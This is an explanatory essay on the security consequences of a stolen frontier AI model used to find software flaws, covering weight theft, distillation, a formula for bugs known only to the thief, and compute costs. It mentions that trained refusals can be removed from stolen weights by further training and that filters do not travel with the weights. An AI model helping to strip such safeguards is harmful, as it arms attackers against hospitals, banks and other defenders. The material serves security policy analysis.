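# When attackers steal the AI model that defenders use: who gains in computer security

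## What each side has when a frontier model is stolen

Computer security is largely a race between defenders and attackers to find mistakes in software. Defenders, meaning the companies and volunteers who write programs and the teams who run them, want to repair the mistakes, while attackers want to use them to break in. AI models now do a growing share of this searching for both sides. A frontier model, one of the most capable at the time it is built, can read a program's code, identify a possible error, run the program to check it, and write up the result. The companies that train these models mostly keep them on their own servers and decide who may use them, so they have some power to favor defenders.

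Theft would end that control. The thief would take the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. RAND, a US research institute, described them in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) as the parameters that "encode the core capabilities of an AI model". Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. If a government with its own hackers stole a model that browser makers, banks and hospitals rely on to find and fix flaws in their software, both sides would search for flaws with the same skill. It is not obvious which side would gain more.

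### One flaw, from discovery to repair

In a hypothetical case, a few volunteers maintain a small program that opens picture files, and phone makers and hospitals have built it into their products. Every picture file begins with its width and height. The volunteers forgot to make the program check those numbers against the rest of the file, so a picture with a false width crashes the program. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that someone can use to break the software's security.

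Crashing a program is only a nuisance, but to reach a hospital's records an attacker needs an exploit, a working method of using a software flaw to attack a system. Many flaws never lead to one. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that they think would be hard to turn into an exploit.

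Nobody notices the missing check for six years. During that time it is a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. On March 1 a researcher finds it and privately tells the volunteers, who publish a fix, called a patch, on March 20. The flaw is now an n-day. Anyone can compare the old code with the new to see what was wrong, and every machine still running the old version is exposed. Phones get the patch within two weeks. The hospital has to test each update on its scanners, so it does not install the patch until June. Its patch gap, the time between the patch's release and its installation, is nearly three months. An attacker who had found the flaw on February 1 and kept quiet would have been the only one who knew about it for four weeks, and could have kept using it against the hospital until June.

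Until early 2026, AI models were far better at finding and fixing flaws than at building exploits. On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic held the new model back from general release and offered it first to selected defenders through a program called Project Glasswing, so attackers now had a strong reason to steal the model those defenders were using to repair software.

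### What the thief carries off

The thief gets all of the model's skill, so the stolen copy finds flaws and writes exploits as well as the original did on the day of the theft.

The thief also gets privacy, because the developer can't see what the model does on the thief's own machines. A paying customer's requests pass through the developer's servers, where the developer can look for signs of an attack and close the account. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's assessment of its own risks, reports that Anthropic caught several attacks made through compromised customer accounts only by looking across many requests over time.

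A thief can also escape the model's safeguards. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, and they add filters that block some of what the training misses. The filters are separate software and do not come with the weights. The trained refusals do come with the weights, but Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* points out that a thief can remove them with further training.

The developer keeps its data centers, so a thief has to find chips elsewhere. Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could undercut OpenAI by selling access to a stolen model, because such a state lacks the hardware and the economies of scale. A hacking unit needs far less hardware because it doesn't serve the public, though how much less depends on how widely it wants to search.

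The developer also keeps its staff and what they know. A thief can learn the model's architecture from the weights but, in Banerjee's view, not much else. In a later report on protecting this know-how, RAND found it spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. This means that copying the weights does not capture the know-how, but also that the know-how is harder to guard. Banerjee suspects that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the developer's technical secrets too.

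The harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and lets it work as an agent, is much easier to replace. Carlini and colleagues used a simple one, with an isolated machine, a paragraph of instructions and a final pass to discard trivial reports. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) adds that offensive agent frameworks that are free to download reproduce much of the scaffolding behind a suspected state-sponsored campaign of 2025. A thief without Anthropic's harness would perhaps need some weeks of engineering to replace it.

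A thief cannot get updates or the next model by doing more engineering around an old copy. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a system that Anthropic's staff were already using heavily in August 2026 and that the company had no plans to release. Anthropic saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though the jump was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. A thief who had copied only the best model available to customers that summer would have been behind Anthropic's own engineers from the first day.

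### Why a state might want the weights, and why it might not bother

*The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to a US House subcommittee on behalf of an industry body, said that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents at every stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to stealing data. A group that does this through a commercial service risks having its requests refused, its account closed and its activity described in the developer's next threat report, and using a stolen copy removes those risks.

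A state may also want a stolen model to speed up its own AI research. Banerjee argues that the case for theft is strongest for models that the public cannot yet use. If an internal model made its developer's research five times faster, it could do the same for a lagging country that stole it. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* likewise treats these internal systems as the ones most worth stealing. The incentive may also be growing. According to ai.rud.is's summary, Anthropic believes that tighter customer checks and other barriers make it harder to get unrestricted AI through the legitimate service, which makes theft more attractive by comparison.

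The first doubt is that attackers have alternatives to theft. One is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Meserole warned that it carries over capability without the safeguards, and so yields part of what a theft would. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic accused seven labs based in China of distilling its models since February 2026, and the largest operation peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has built defenses that clearly reduce the coding and hacking skill a copyist gains, but it calls them "not yet highly robust".

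The other alternative is to download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to use. In the week of the Mythos announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that some researchers thought smaller, cheaper open models could already do much of what Mythos did. By August, the blogger at ai.rud.is considered the open-weight GLM-5.3 as capable as Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. Meserole likewise testified that the hacking skill of the 2026 models was on a trend visible for nearly two years. If so, others will reach any given level before long, and a theft gives the thief a temporary lead. The Cipher Brief cites estimates, made after the success of China's DeepSeek model, that Chinese AI was seven to ten months behind. China would therefore gain roughly those months from a theft, while a state without strong labs of its own would gain the difference in capability between the stolen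 model and the best free one.

Banerjee, in what he calls a hastily written post, adds that a stolen model would earn little money, that exposure would cause diplomatic harm, and that attackers might get only one chance because the developer would tighten its security after a theft. He would not be surprised, though, if they got many. Earning money hardly matters to an intelligence service that wants to break into foreign networks. The availability of free models that are nearly as good does matter to it, and testers can measure how close they are.

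### No publicly known theft

As of the first week of December 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. The nearest known incidents involved other kinds of access. In April 2026, a few contractors at data-labeling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, which gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. They could use the model but had no copy of it, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* states that nobody took weights. In September, researchers at the firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code during security testing, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). When public figures accuse China of stealing American models, they may mean distillation. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch,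 a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, on "theft via distillation of U.S. frontier models".

The silence is weak evidence that nothing has happened. A state that planned to attack with a stolen model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developers' defenses are not built to stop one. RAND rates the protection of model weights on five levels. Level 3 keeps out criminals, and only levels 4 and 5 aim to stop skilled government hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of December 4 that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Yet in August the company had written that state attackers with novel chains of zero-days were "out of scope" for its protections, and that no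 frontier developer met that standard. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, told the newspaper that better protection would take isolated systems, stronger supply-chain controls and less access for employees. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) notes that such measures could slow the development of new models.

### The same model on both sides

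Saying that the thief and the defenders have "the same model" assumes that the stolen copy is complete, that the thief has enough chips to run it and a harness about as good as the defenders', and that the defenders can use the model's full skill.

The assumption about the defenders is the weakest. By August 2026 Anthropic was offering the same weights as Mythos 5, which was available by invitation, and as Fable 5, which was on general release with broader filters. Fable 5 might block a legitimate request from a software company outside the invited group to test whether a flaw was exploitable. A thief with the same weights would face no filters and so would have a more useful tool than the company.

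Where the assumptions do hold, neither side has the better model. The skill itself doesn't favor either side, since Carlini and colleagues observe that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. They expect the advantage to go to whichever side gets the most out of the tools, possibly attackers in the short term and defenders in the long term. Their precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software random input until something breaks. When fuzzers first came into large-scale use, people feared they would help attackers find more flaws. They did, but they also became a mainstay of defense. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because a fuzzer produces crashes and leaves a human expert to build the exploit, while Mythos Preview can do both.

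The two sides can still differ in compute, labor, head start, access to source code, and access to newer models. Compute determines how many times each side can run the model on the picture program's code and all the other code that matters. Defenders need volunteers to confirm a report and write the patch, while attackers need people to plan and run an attack. Defenders get a head start if they can use the model before the thief has it. If the volunteers get access in April and the theft comes in July, they have three months to find the missing check. Anyone can read the picture program's source code, but the hospital's booking system is closed, so its supplier can show the model code that the thief doesn't have. The developer's next model may also find a flaw that the stolen copy misses every time.

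## Counting the bugs that only the thief has found

The missing check in the picture program is a single bug. A browser or an operating system has many, and nobody knows how many. The count that matters to users is the number of thief-only bugs, meaning those that the thief has found and the defenders have not yet fixed. The name is slightly loose, because it also covers bugs that defenders know about but have not fixed, which the thief can use just as well.

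### The formula

A run is one complete attempt by the model to find bugs in a program, in which it reads the code, tests for possible bugs and writes a report. One run misses most of the bugs, and another may find different ones because the model's output is partly random. Suppose each run has a 1% chance of finding the missing check, and so a 99% chance of missing it. The chance that two runs both miss it is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. The chance that every run misses it falls to about one half after 69 runs and below 1% after 500.

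In the general case, each run has a chance pᵢ of finding bug i. We assume for now that this chance is the same for both sides. Defenders make D runs and fix a share f of the bugs they find. The thief makes A runs.

The chance that the defenders miss bug i in every run is (1 − pᵢ)ᴰ, so the chance that they find it is one minus that. Multiplying by f gives the chance that they have found and fixed it, and subtracting the result from one gives the chance that it is still open. The thief's chance of having found it is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴬ. If luck on one side has no effect on luck on the other, the chance that the bug is both open and in the thief's hands is the product of the two. Adding up over all the bugs gives:

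Expected thief-only bugs = Σᵢ [1 − f(1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴰ)] × [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴬ]

Each advantage one side might have over the other changes one of these variables. Compute determines D and A, and labor largely determines f. A head start lets defenders complete some of their runs before the thief begins. Source code or a newer model raises pᵢ for the side that has it.

### What happens when both sides search more

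Suppose a program has 100 bugs, each with a 1% chance of discovery per run, and the defenders fix every bug they find. After 10 runs each, the thief and the defenders have each found nearly ten bugs, mostly different ones, so the defenders have missed about 8.6 of the thief's. That number peaks at about 25 after 69 runs each, when each side has found half of the bugs. It falls to 23 after 100 runs each and to 0.65 after 500.

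| Runs by each side | 100 bugs at 1%, all finds fixed | 100 bugs at 1%, half of finds fixed | 10,000 bugs at 0.01%, all finds fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.6 | 9.1 | 10 |
| 69 | 25 | 38 | 68 |
| 100 | 23 | 43 | 99 |
| 500 | 0.65 | 50 | 464 |

So if both sides keep doubling their searching, the thief gains at first and the defenders gain later. The defenders still aren't safe when the expected number of bugs known only to the thief is 0.65. If finding one bug doesn't change the odds of finding another, the thief has a 48% chance of holding at least one, which may be enough for an attack.

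The last column describes a program with 10,000 bugs, each a hundred times harder to find. A run still finds one bug on average, so early on neither side could tell the two programs apart. After 500 runs each side has found about 488 bugs. Both sides have found only about 24 of these, so about 464 are known only to the thief. That number peaks at 2,500 after about 6,900 runs by each side and falls below one only after about 92,000.

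The middle column uses the program with 100 bugs again, but assumes defenders fix only half of the bugs they find, perhaps because they have too few people to write patches. At 500 runs each, both sides know about nearly every bug, and the thief can use 50 of them. More searching never lowers that number. If defenders fix 90% of the bugs they find, the number peaks at about 28 and then settles near 10. Past a certain point, defenders gain more from fixing another bug than from finding one.

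### Why growth helps the attacker first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, described this pattern years before any AI model could find bugs at scale. They wanted to know what happens to the balance between attack and defense when both sides invest more. In their simplest model of zero-days, one unit of effort finds one bug. If N is the total number of bugs, the attacker ends up with

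min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With 100 bugs and 50 units of effort each, that is 50 × 50/100, or 25, the same peak as before. The two models differ at higher levels of effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe let each side find new bugs at a steady rate until none remain, so the defenders have found them all at 100 units. With random runs, the defenders keep finding bugs they already have, so the last few take a long time. Garfinkel and Dafoe checked this kind of diminishing return and concluded that it doesn't change the basic pattern, which they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

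They explain the pattern by comparing it to a wall along a border. A wall along half the border does little good because the attacker can go around it, so completing the wall makes it far more than twice as useful. In software, when attackers and defenders have each found only a few bugs, they have probably found different ones, and the attacker can exploit those the defenders missed. Once the defenders have found nearly all the bugs, few are left to exploit.

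The argument holds only if defenders can cover every point of attack and a fully covered point is useless to the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defenses can fully cover a warship, since large numbers of interceptors get in each other's way. In that case, more missiles on both sides would probably just help the attacker. Software can fail the second condition, because defenders may find a bug without fixing it. If they fix only half of the bugs they find, even a perfect search leaves the thief plenty to exploit.

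Garfinkel and Dafoe also measure the balance by how few resources an attacker needs to reach a given result. In the 100-bug program, if the defenders have made 100 runs and fixed what they found, the thief needs only about three runs to expect one thief-only bug. If the defenders have made 400 runs, the thief needs about 81. Once they have made more than roughly 460, the thief can't expect even one, however many runs it makes. This is the most hopeful result in the mathematical model for defenders facing a state with a great deal of hardware, but it holds only if they fix everything they find and the AI model is able to find every bug.

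The scaling argument also requires defenders to search for bugs. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that it fits companies such as Google but has little bearing on what they call trailing-edge organizations, which run old software and spend little on security. A software maker that never runs the model leaves the thief all 50 of the bugs that 69 runs would find. Murphy and Stone add that bugs differ in value, that some attacks need several bugs at once, and that a fix can introduce a new bug.

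Counting bugs also measures only part of security. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, and most of them have nothing to do with finding bugs. For instance, defenders can watch their own networks, and attackers can choose when to strike. Lohn concluded that no single answer covers the whole field. The formula addresses the narrower question of how many ways in the thief has to choose from.

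### Are bugs sparse or dense?

500 runs could leave the thief with less than one bug or with 464, depending on how many bugs there are and how hard they are to find. Security researchers were arguing about whether bugs are sparse or dense long before AI. If they are sparse, each fix removes a noticeable part of what an attacker could use, but if they are dense, defenders can fix them for years and hardly reduce the attacker's supply.

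According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that an attacker is unlikely to have found any particular bug that a defender finds, so defensive searching does little to reduce the attacker's stock of bugs. Their own model gives the same result when both sides search lightly, but a different one when the search is thorough and the supply of bugs is finite.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves how much depends on that proviso. The paper studies attacks on AI systems, such as malicious prompts, but the mathematics also applies to software bugs. Suppose there are N possible attacks, each round of testing has at least a chance ε of finding any given attack that is still open, and every repair works and lasts. The chance that any attack is still open after t rounds is then at most N(1 − ε)ᵗ. For 100 bugs and a 1% chance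 of finding each one per round, that bound falls to 1% after about 920 rounds. For 10,000 bugs and a 0.01% chance, it takes about 138,000 rounds. If the set of possible attacks keeps growing without limit, defenders can still eventually close each particular one, but there may never be a moment when all of them are closed. Software that gains features every month is closer to this case than to one with a fixed set of attacks.

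Nobody can count undiscovered bugs directly, so researchers have measured how often two parties find the same bug. Andy Ozment looked at Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 for bugs credited to more than one finder, and got a rate of just under 8%.

Two larger studies followed in 2017, when the policy question was whether the US government should keep the bugs it knew about or report them. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart, studied a collection of exploits that one group had privately built up. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the risk that someone else would find a given underlying bug was 5.7% within a year and less than 1% within the first ninety days. The average exploit had a life expectancy of 6.9 years. These figures would reassure anyone keeping exploits secret, but the collection was small and may not have been typical.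 In slides for Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Ablon warned that the choice of time interval can considerably change the measured rate of rediscovery.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 bugs reported to software makers and counted those that at least two people or groups had found independently. The share was 12.7% overall, with 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. An earlier version of the paper gave rates about three points higher for the two browsers, partly because Google's automatic testing system had filed duplicates of its own reports. The researchers also looked at five serious vulnerabilities in a leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Someone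 else had already found one of them, but the researchers advised readers not to make much of so small a sample.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different kinds of bug hunters. People who report bugs to Google for a reward tend to search the same places, while a private group that wants its exploits to last has reason to search elsewhere. The thief is more like the private group, so RAND's lower figure is probably the better guide to the period before AI.

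Neither figure shows whether bugs are sparse or dense. In the formula with equal pᵢ, the overlap rate is the share of all bugs that the other side has found. An overlap of 5.7% would result from about 6 runs on the 100-bug program and from about 590 runs on the 10,000-bug program. The number of bugs found distinguishes the two cases. At that overlap rate, a team that has found 6 bugs is probably facing about 100 in all, and one that has found 570 is probably facing about 10,000. The old rates do suggest that human researchers had found only a small share of the bugs, and at that stage more searching by both sides helps the attacker.

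### How far two copies of one model overlap

So far we have assumed that every bug is equally hard to find. Real bugs vary in difficulty, and this matters when attackers and defenders use the same model, because a bug that is easy for one copy to find is also easy for the other.

Suppose that, of 100 bugs, ten each have a 10% chance of discovery per run and the model can't find the other ninety. A run still finds one bug on average. After 10 runs, each side has found about 6.5 bugs, but only 2.3 of the thief's are bugs the defenders haven't found, compared with 8.6 when all the bugs were equally hard. The defenders benefit without doing extra work because the thief keeps finding bugs they have already fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe also suggested that optimized tools might overlap more in what they find than people do, and calculated that more overlap would favor the defender.

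Accounts from developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, suggest that different people are finding the same bugs. Tarreau (2026), a developer who handles the kernel's security reports, wrote in April that two or three reports had come in each week about two years earlier. By 2026 there were five to ten a day, and most were correct. Every day, his team was also seeing two people report the same bug, possibly using slightly different tools, which had "never happened before". Later that month, the kernel developer Greg KH (2026) wrote in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that different groups were sending duplicates within the few days it takes to merge a fix. In May, Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quoted the kernel's creator on the "enormous duplication" caused by people using the same tools. New kernel documentation said that several researchers tend to find the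 same bug at once when they use AI, often on the same day. According to Tom's Hardware, the documentation now instructs people to report such bugs in public.

A change from almost no duplicates to daily ones is hard to explain without AI, and it fits poorly with Rescorla's picture. But none of these developers gave a rate, so we can't compare their experience with the 5.7% or the 12.7%. More reports would also produce more duplicates even if each person's finds were as scattered as before. And maintainers only see the bugs that people report, while a thief would not report a bug that nobody else had found.

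The thief can also search differently from the defenders, by writing its own harness and prompts and pointing the model at code that others neglect. In the example with ten easy bugs, suppose that five of the defenders' ten are also easy for the thief's setup, along with five others that the defenders' setup never finds. After 10 runs, there are about 4.4 bugs that only the thief has found, instead of 2.3. More runs by the defenders would not find the extra five. They would have to change how they search, which is a good reason to use a variety of harnesses, prompts and models.

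Attackers and defenders also want different things from a search. Herr and colleagues point out that an intelligence agency may be able to combine several weak or awkward bugs into a working exploit, while a less capable group has to wait for one that is useful on its own. Carlini and colleagues discarded trivial reports, which is sensible when maintainers are short of time, but a state could be collecting reports of that kind.

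Heavy overlap can also mislead defenders. Two teams can estimate how many bugs a program has by multiplying the lengths of their lists and dividing by the number of shared finds. In the uneven example, each list has about 6.5 bugs and 4.2 of them are shared, which gives an estimate of ten, though the program has 100. The estimate covers only the bugs that this model can find, and a newer model may find the rest. So when everyone starts sending the kernel developers the same bugs, the kernel may be nearly free of bugs, or this generation of tools may just have found most of what it can.

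### The same model attacking and defending

Watching the two sides compete would be better evidence than a calculation, and Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) arranged something close to that in *Cybersecurity AI*. They entered AI agents in 23 matches of an Attack/Defense contest, in which two teams receive identical vulnerable machines and each has to protect its own while breaking into the other's. Each match lasted 15 minutes. Each team had one agent for attack and one for defense, all running on Claude Sonnet 4, a model Anthropic released in May 2025. The defending agent had full administrator access to its machine, while the attacking agent had only the other machine's network address.

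The 23 matches gave 46 results for each role. Defenders patched at least one vulnerability in 54.3% of them, and attackers got into the other machine in 28.3%. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would occur about one time in fifty. But a patch is little use if it breaks the service. The defenders' rate fell to 23.9% when Balassone and colleagues counted only those who had patched something and kept their services fully available, and to 15.2% when they also required that no attacker had got in. Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

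The contest found no clear winner, but this doesn't show that the two sides are equal. With 46 results, the data are consistent with attackers leading the defenders who kept their services running by as much as 22 points, or trailing them by as much as 14. The measures are also hard to compare, because a defender who patches one hole may leave another open. Over half the matches were draws, and in the most common outcome neither side captured anything. The agents sometimes needed human help. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software they used.

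The most useful finding for the formula, which bears on f, is that only 11 of the 25 defenders who patched something kept their services fully available. The others often failed because the agent had changed settings unrelated to the vulnerability. Later models are probably more careful. The contest also leaves out most of what would matter after a theft. Fifteen minutes is too short for a long search, the defenders had no head start, and a patch took effect at once on the only machine that needed it. The experiment also didn't record whether attackers and defenders had found the same bugs.

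*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the arrival of new bugs, which both the contest and the formula ignore. It treats open vulnerabilities as a queue, where each one waits until a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. In one example, five new vulnerabilities appear per unit of time, the defenders' patching rate is set at half that, and attackers exploit 2.06.

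In Yun and colleagues' example, AI then speeds everything up fourfold. The typical length of the queue stays the same, but exploits rise to 8.24 per unit of time. This increase is exactly fourfold, although their introduction describes the increase under equal speed-up as more than proportional. If only the attackers and the arrival of new vulnerabilities speed up, exploits rise to 13.23. About 41% of new vulnerabilities end in an exploit in both the original case and the equal speed-up, compared with about 66% when the defenders do not speed up.

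The equal speed-up looks bad for defenders mainly because it also speeds up the arrival of new bugs. Twenty vulnerabilities arrive where five did before, and patching is still set at only half the rate of arrival. If AI sped up patching and attacking but not the arrival of bugs, defenders could patch ten for every five that appeared, and the queue would shrink. In another of the paper's examples, where 100 vulnerabilities arrive per unit of time, attackers exploit 6.79 of them if patching is set at the same rate but only 0.29 if it is set at twice that rate.

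The queue model doesn't represent what each side knows. It lets attackers exploit any open vulnerability without having to find it first, so it cannot show whether two copies of the same AI would find the same ones. It does show that defenders have to outpace the supply of new bugs as well as the thief. AI could increase or reduce that supply. Murphy and Stone cite Lohn's expectation that AI will bring "a larger number of more complex products to defend", and that it may also help people design software with fewer flaws. Defenders could plausibly find all the bugs in software like the picture program, which hardly changes from year to year. They could not plausibly do so in a browser that ships new code every few weeks, unless its makers search the new code before they release it.

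## Compute: how much searching each side can pay for

Every run costs money, so D and A in the formula depend on what each side can spend. Defenders usually buy their runs from the developer, which charges by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. The thief pays the developer nothing but has to find machines to run the model on.

### What a stolen model needs to run

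A computer that runs a model has to hold the weights in the memory of its accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic for AI. For each token the model reads or writes, the chips compute with some or all of those weights. The thief therefore pays once for enough memory to hold the model, and then pays for the computation on every token.

Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their models, but many makers of open-weight models do. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, tested the hacking skill of one such model, Qwen 3.5 397B A17B, which has 397 billion weights and uses 17 billion of them for each token. At one byte each, the weights take up 397 gigabytes, so they fit on two Nvidia B300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each. A standard server has eight of these chips, which leaves plenty of memory for the text of many runs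 at once.

*Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the price of a black-market B300 rack had risen to $2.8 million by November 2026. If we assume, pessimistically for the thief, that this buys only one eight-chip server, and that the server lasts three years, it costs about $2,600 a day including electricity. If it processes 10,000 to 50,000 tokens a second, a run of 100 million tokens costs between $60 and $300. The speed is the least certain of these numbers. It depends on how many runs share the server and on how much of each run consists of the model rereading its own earlier text, which takes little compute.

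The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran several models on a simulated company network with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, such a run costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. These list prices are only a rough guide because they may include a profit or a subsidy, but they are low enough to suggest that a thief with black-market hardware would pay more per run than an ordinary customer does.

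A stolen frontier model might also be much larger than Qwen. A model ten times the size would need about 4,000 gigabytes, or two servers, and each run would cost perhaps ten times as much. Anthropic's $85 figure suggests that its models are smaller than that or that it runs them far more efficiently than this estimate assumes.

One server running a Qwen-sized model could make about 3,200 to 15,800 runs of 100 million tokens each in a year. In the earlier example of a program with 100 bugs, 500 runs found nearly all of them, so the server could search 6 to 31 such programs that thoroughly in a year. That is useful to a hacking unit, but it covers only a small part of the world's software.

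Some hacking needs far less compute. Lebovic found that a small Qwen model, which can be compressed to run on a laptop, regularly beat Opus 4.6 in some of his scenarios. He added that it could not replace Opus in general.

### What a bigger token budget buys

A side with more compute can make more runs or let each run go on longer. More runs raise D or A. A longer run raises pᵢ because the model has time to test an idea, see it fail and try another. Longer runs can also find bugs that short runs would never reach.

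Until late 2025, longer runs mostly added cost, with little improvement in results. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely changed one model's score on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skill, then tried newer models with much higher token limits. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the models solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10, and none cost more than $60.

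Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so going from 25 million to 50 million tokens helped about as much as going from 2.5 million to 5 million, at ten times the extra cost. Past some point, extending a run wastes money because the model has made a fatal mistake or met a problem it can't solve. Irregular suggests choosing the run length with the lowest cost per success, counting the cost of failed attempts. Two sides with the same model and similar harnesses would choose about the same length for the same task, so the richer side would spend the rest of its money on more runs or more targets.

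AISI has also measured how the token budget affects a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifts the horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The tokens needed grow nearly in proportion to the human time. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. Newer models gained more than older ones, so a thief who stole a newer model would also get more from each extra dollar of compute.

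The simulated networks, which AISI calls cyber ranges, come closer to a real attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with less than 30 million tokens. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this range and on a simulated industrial plant. Giving a model 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off, and the person running the model needed no special skill. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded from this that, at around £65 for a full attempt, money is increasingly a tighter limit on attackers than expertise, according to techtrenches.dev's *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*.

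Money doesn't make up for every difference between models. In the newest of these tests, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest range in every completed run, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, as a thief would.

Lebovic also gave each model two budgets, 5 million and 25 million tokens. He used ten scenarios built from real flaws that he and his colleagues had found. GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, beat Opus 4.6. Lebovic (2026) found in a follow-up, *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, that DeepSeek v4 Pro was weaker than GLM 5.1 but approached the scenarios differently, so the two together could do more than either alone. Part of a fixed budget may therefore be better spent on a second model than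 on longer runs with the first.

Extra tokens help most when the model can check its own work. A program crash signals that the model has found something. There is no such signal for a flaw in business logic, such as a shop's website that lets one customer open another's invoices. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) gave several models more time and money on ten such tasks, and seven stayed unsolved. Only eight of 160 attempts succeeded, and five of those had finished within the original limits of 20 minutes and $5. GPT-6 Astra refused all 20 of its attempts, but a thief could remove that restriction.

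Watching a network for intruders is another job where extra tokens may do little. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), attack success on Cybench rose with the budget. But when the researchers doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit on a test of investigating security logs, its score rose by only 0.9 points, well within the margin of error. This gives attackers an advantage once they are inside a network, or at least takes one away from defenders. It doesn't affect the search for bugs in code, where both sides do nearly the same task.

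The compute for writing a patch is so cheap by comparison that it hardly matters. On Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find and patch security bugs, the top model in November scored 80% at $3.66 per test, and GPT-6 Sol scored 78% at $1.34.

### Defenders cover everything, the thief chooses

Withers (2025) argued in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), that the cost of running AI could come to favor attackers. Ordinary security software costs almost nothing to run once written, so defenders can use it everywhere. If the best AI works better the longer it runs, the defenders' bill grows with the amount of software they have to protect, while attackers pay only for the part they choose to attack. Human experts have always been expensive in this way, and Withers thinks AI might make automated tools expensive in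 the same way. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, a blog post, relays the writer Drew Breunig's blunter view that defense becomes a race to outspend the attacker.

Suppose defenders have 1,000 programs to protect and each run costs $85. Making 100 runs on each program costs them $8.5 million. A thief who picks ten of those programs can search them just as deeply for $85,000, one percent of what the defenders spend.

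What the thief gets for the money depends on how many bugs there are. The table shows the two imaginary programs from the earlier calculation, on the assumption that the defenders fix every bug they find.

| Defenders' runs per program (total cost) | Thief's runs per program (total cost) | Thief-only bugs per program, 100 bugs at 1% | Thief-only bugs per program, 10,000 bugs at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
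| 100 ($8.5 million) | 100 ($85,000) | 23 | 99 |
| 100 ($8.5 million) | 10,000 ($8.5 million) | 37 | about 6,260 |
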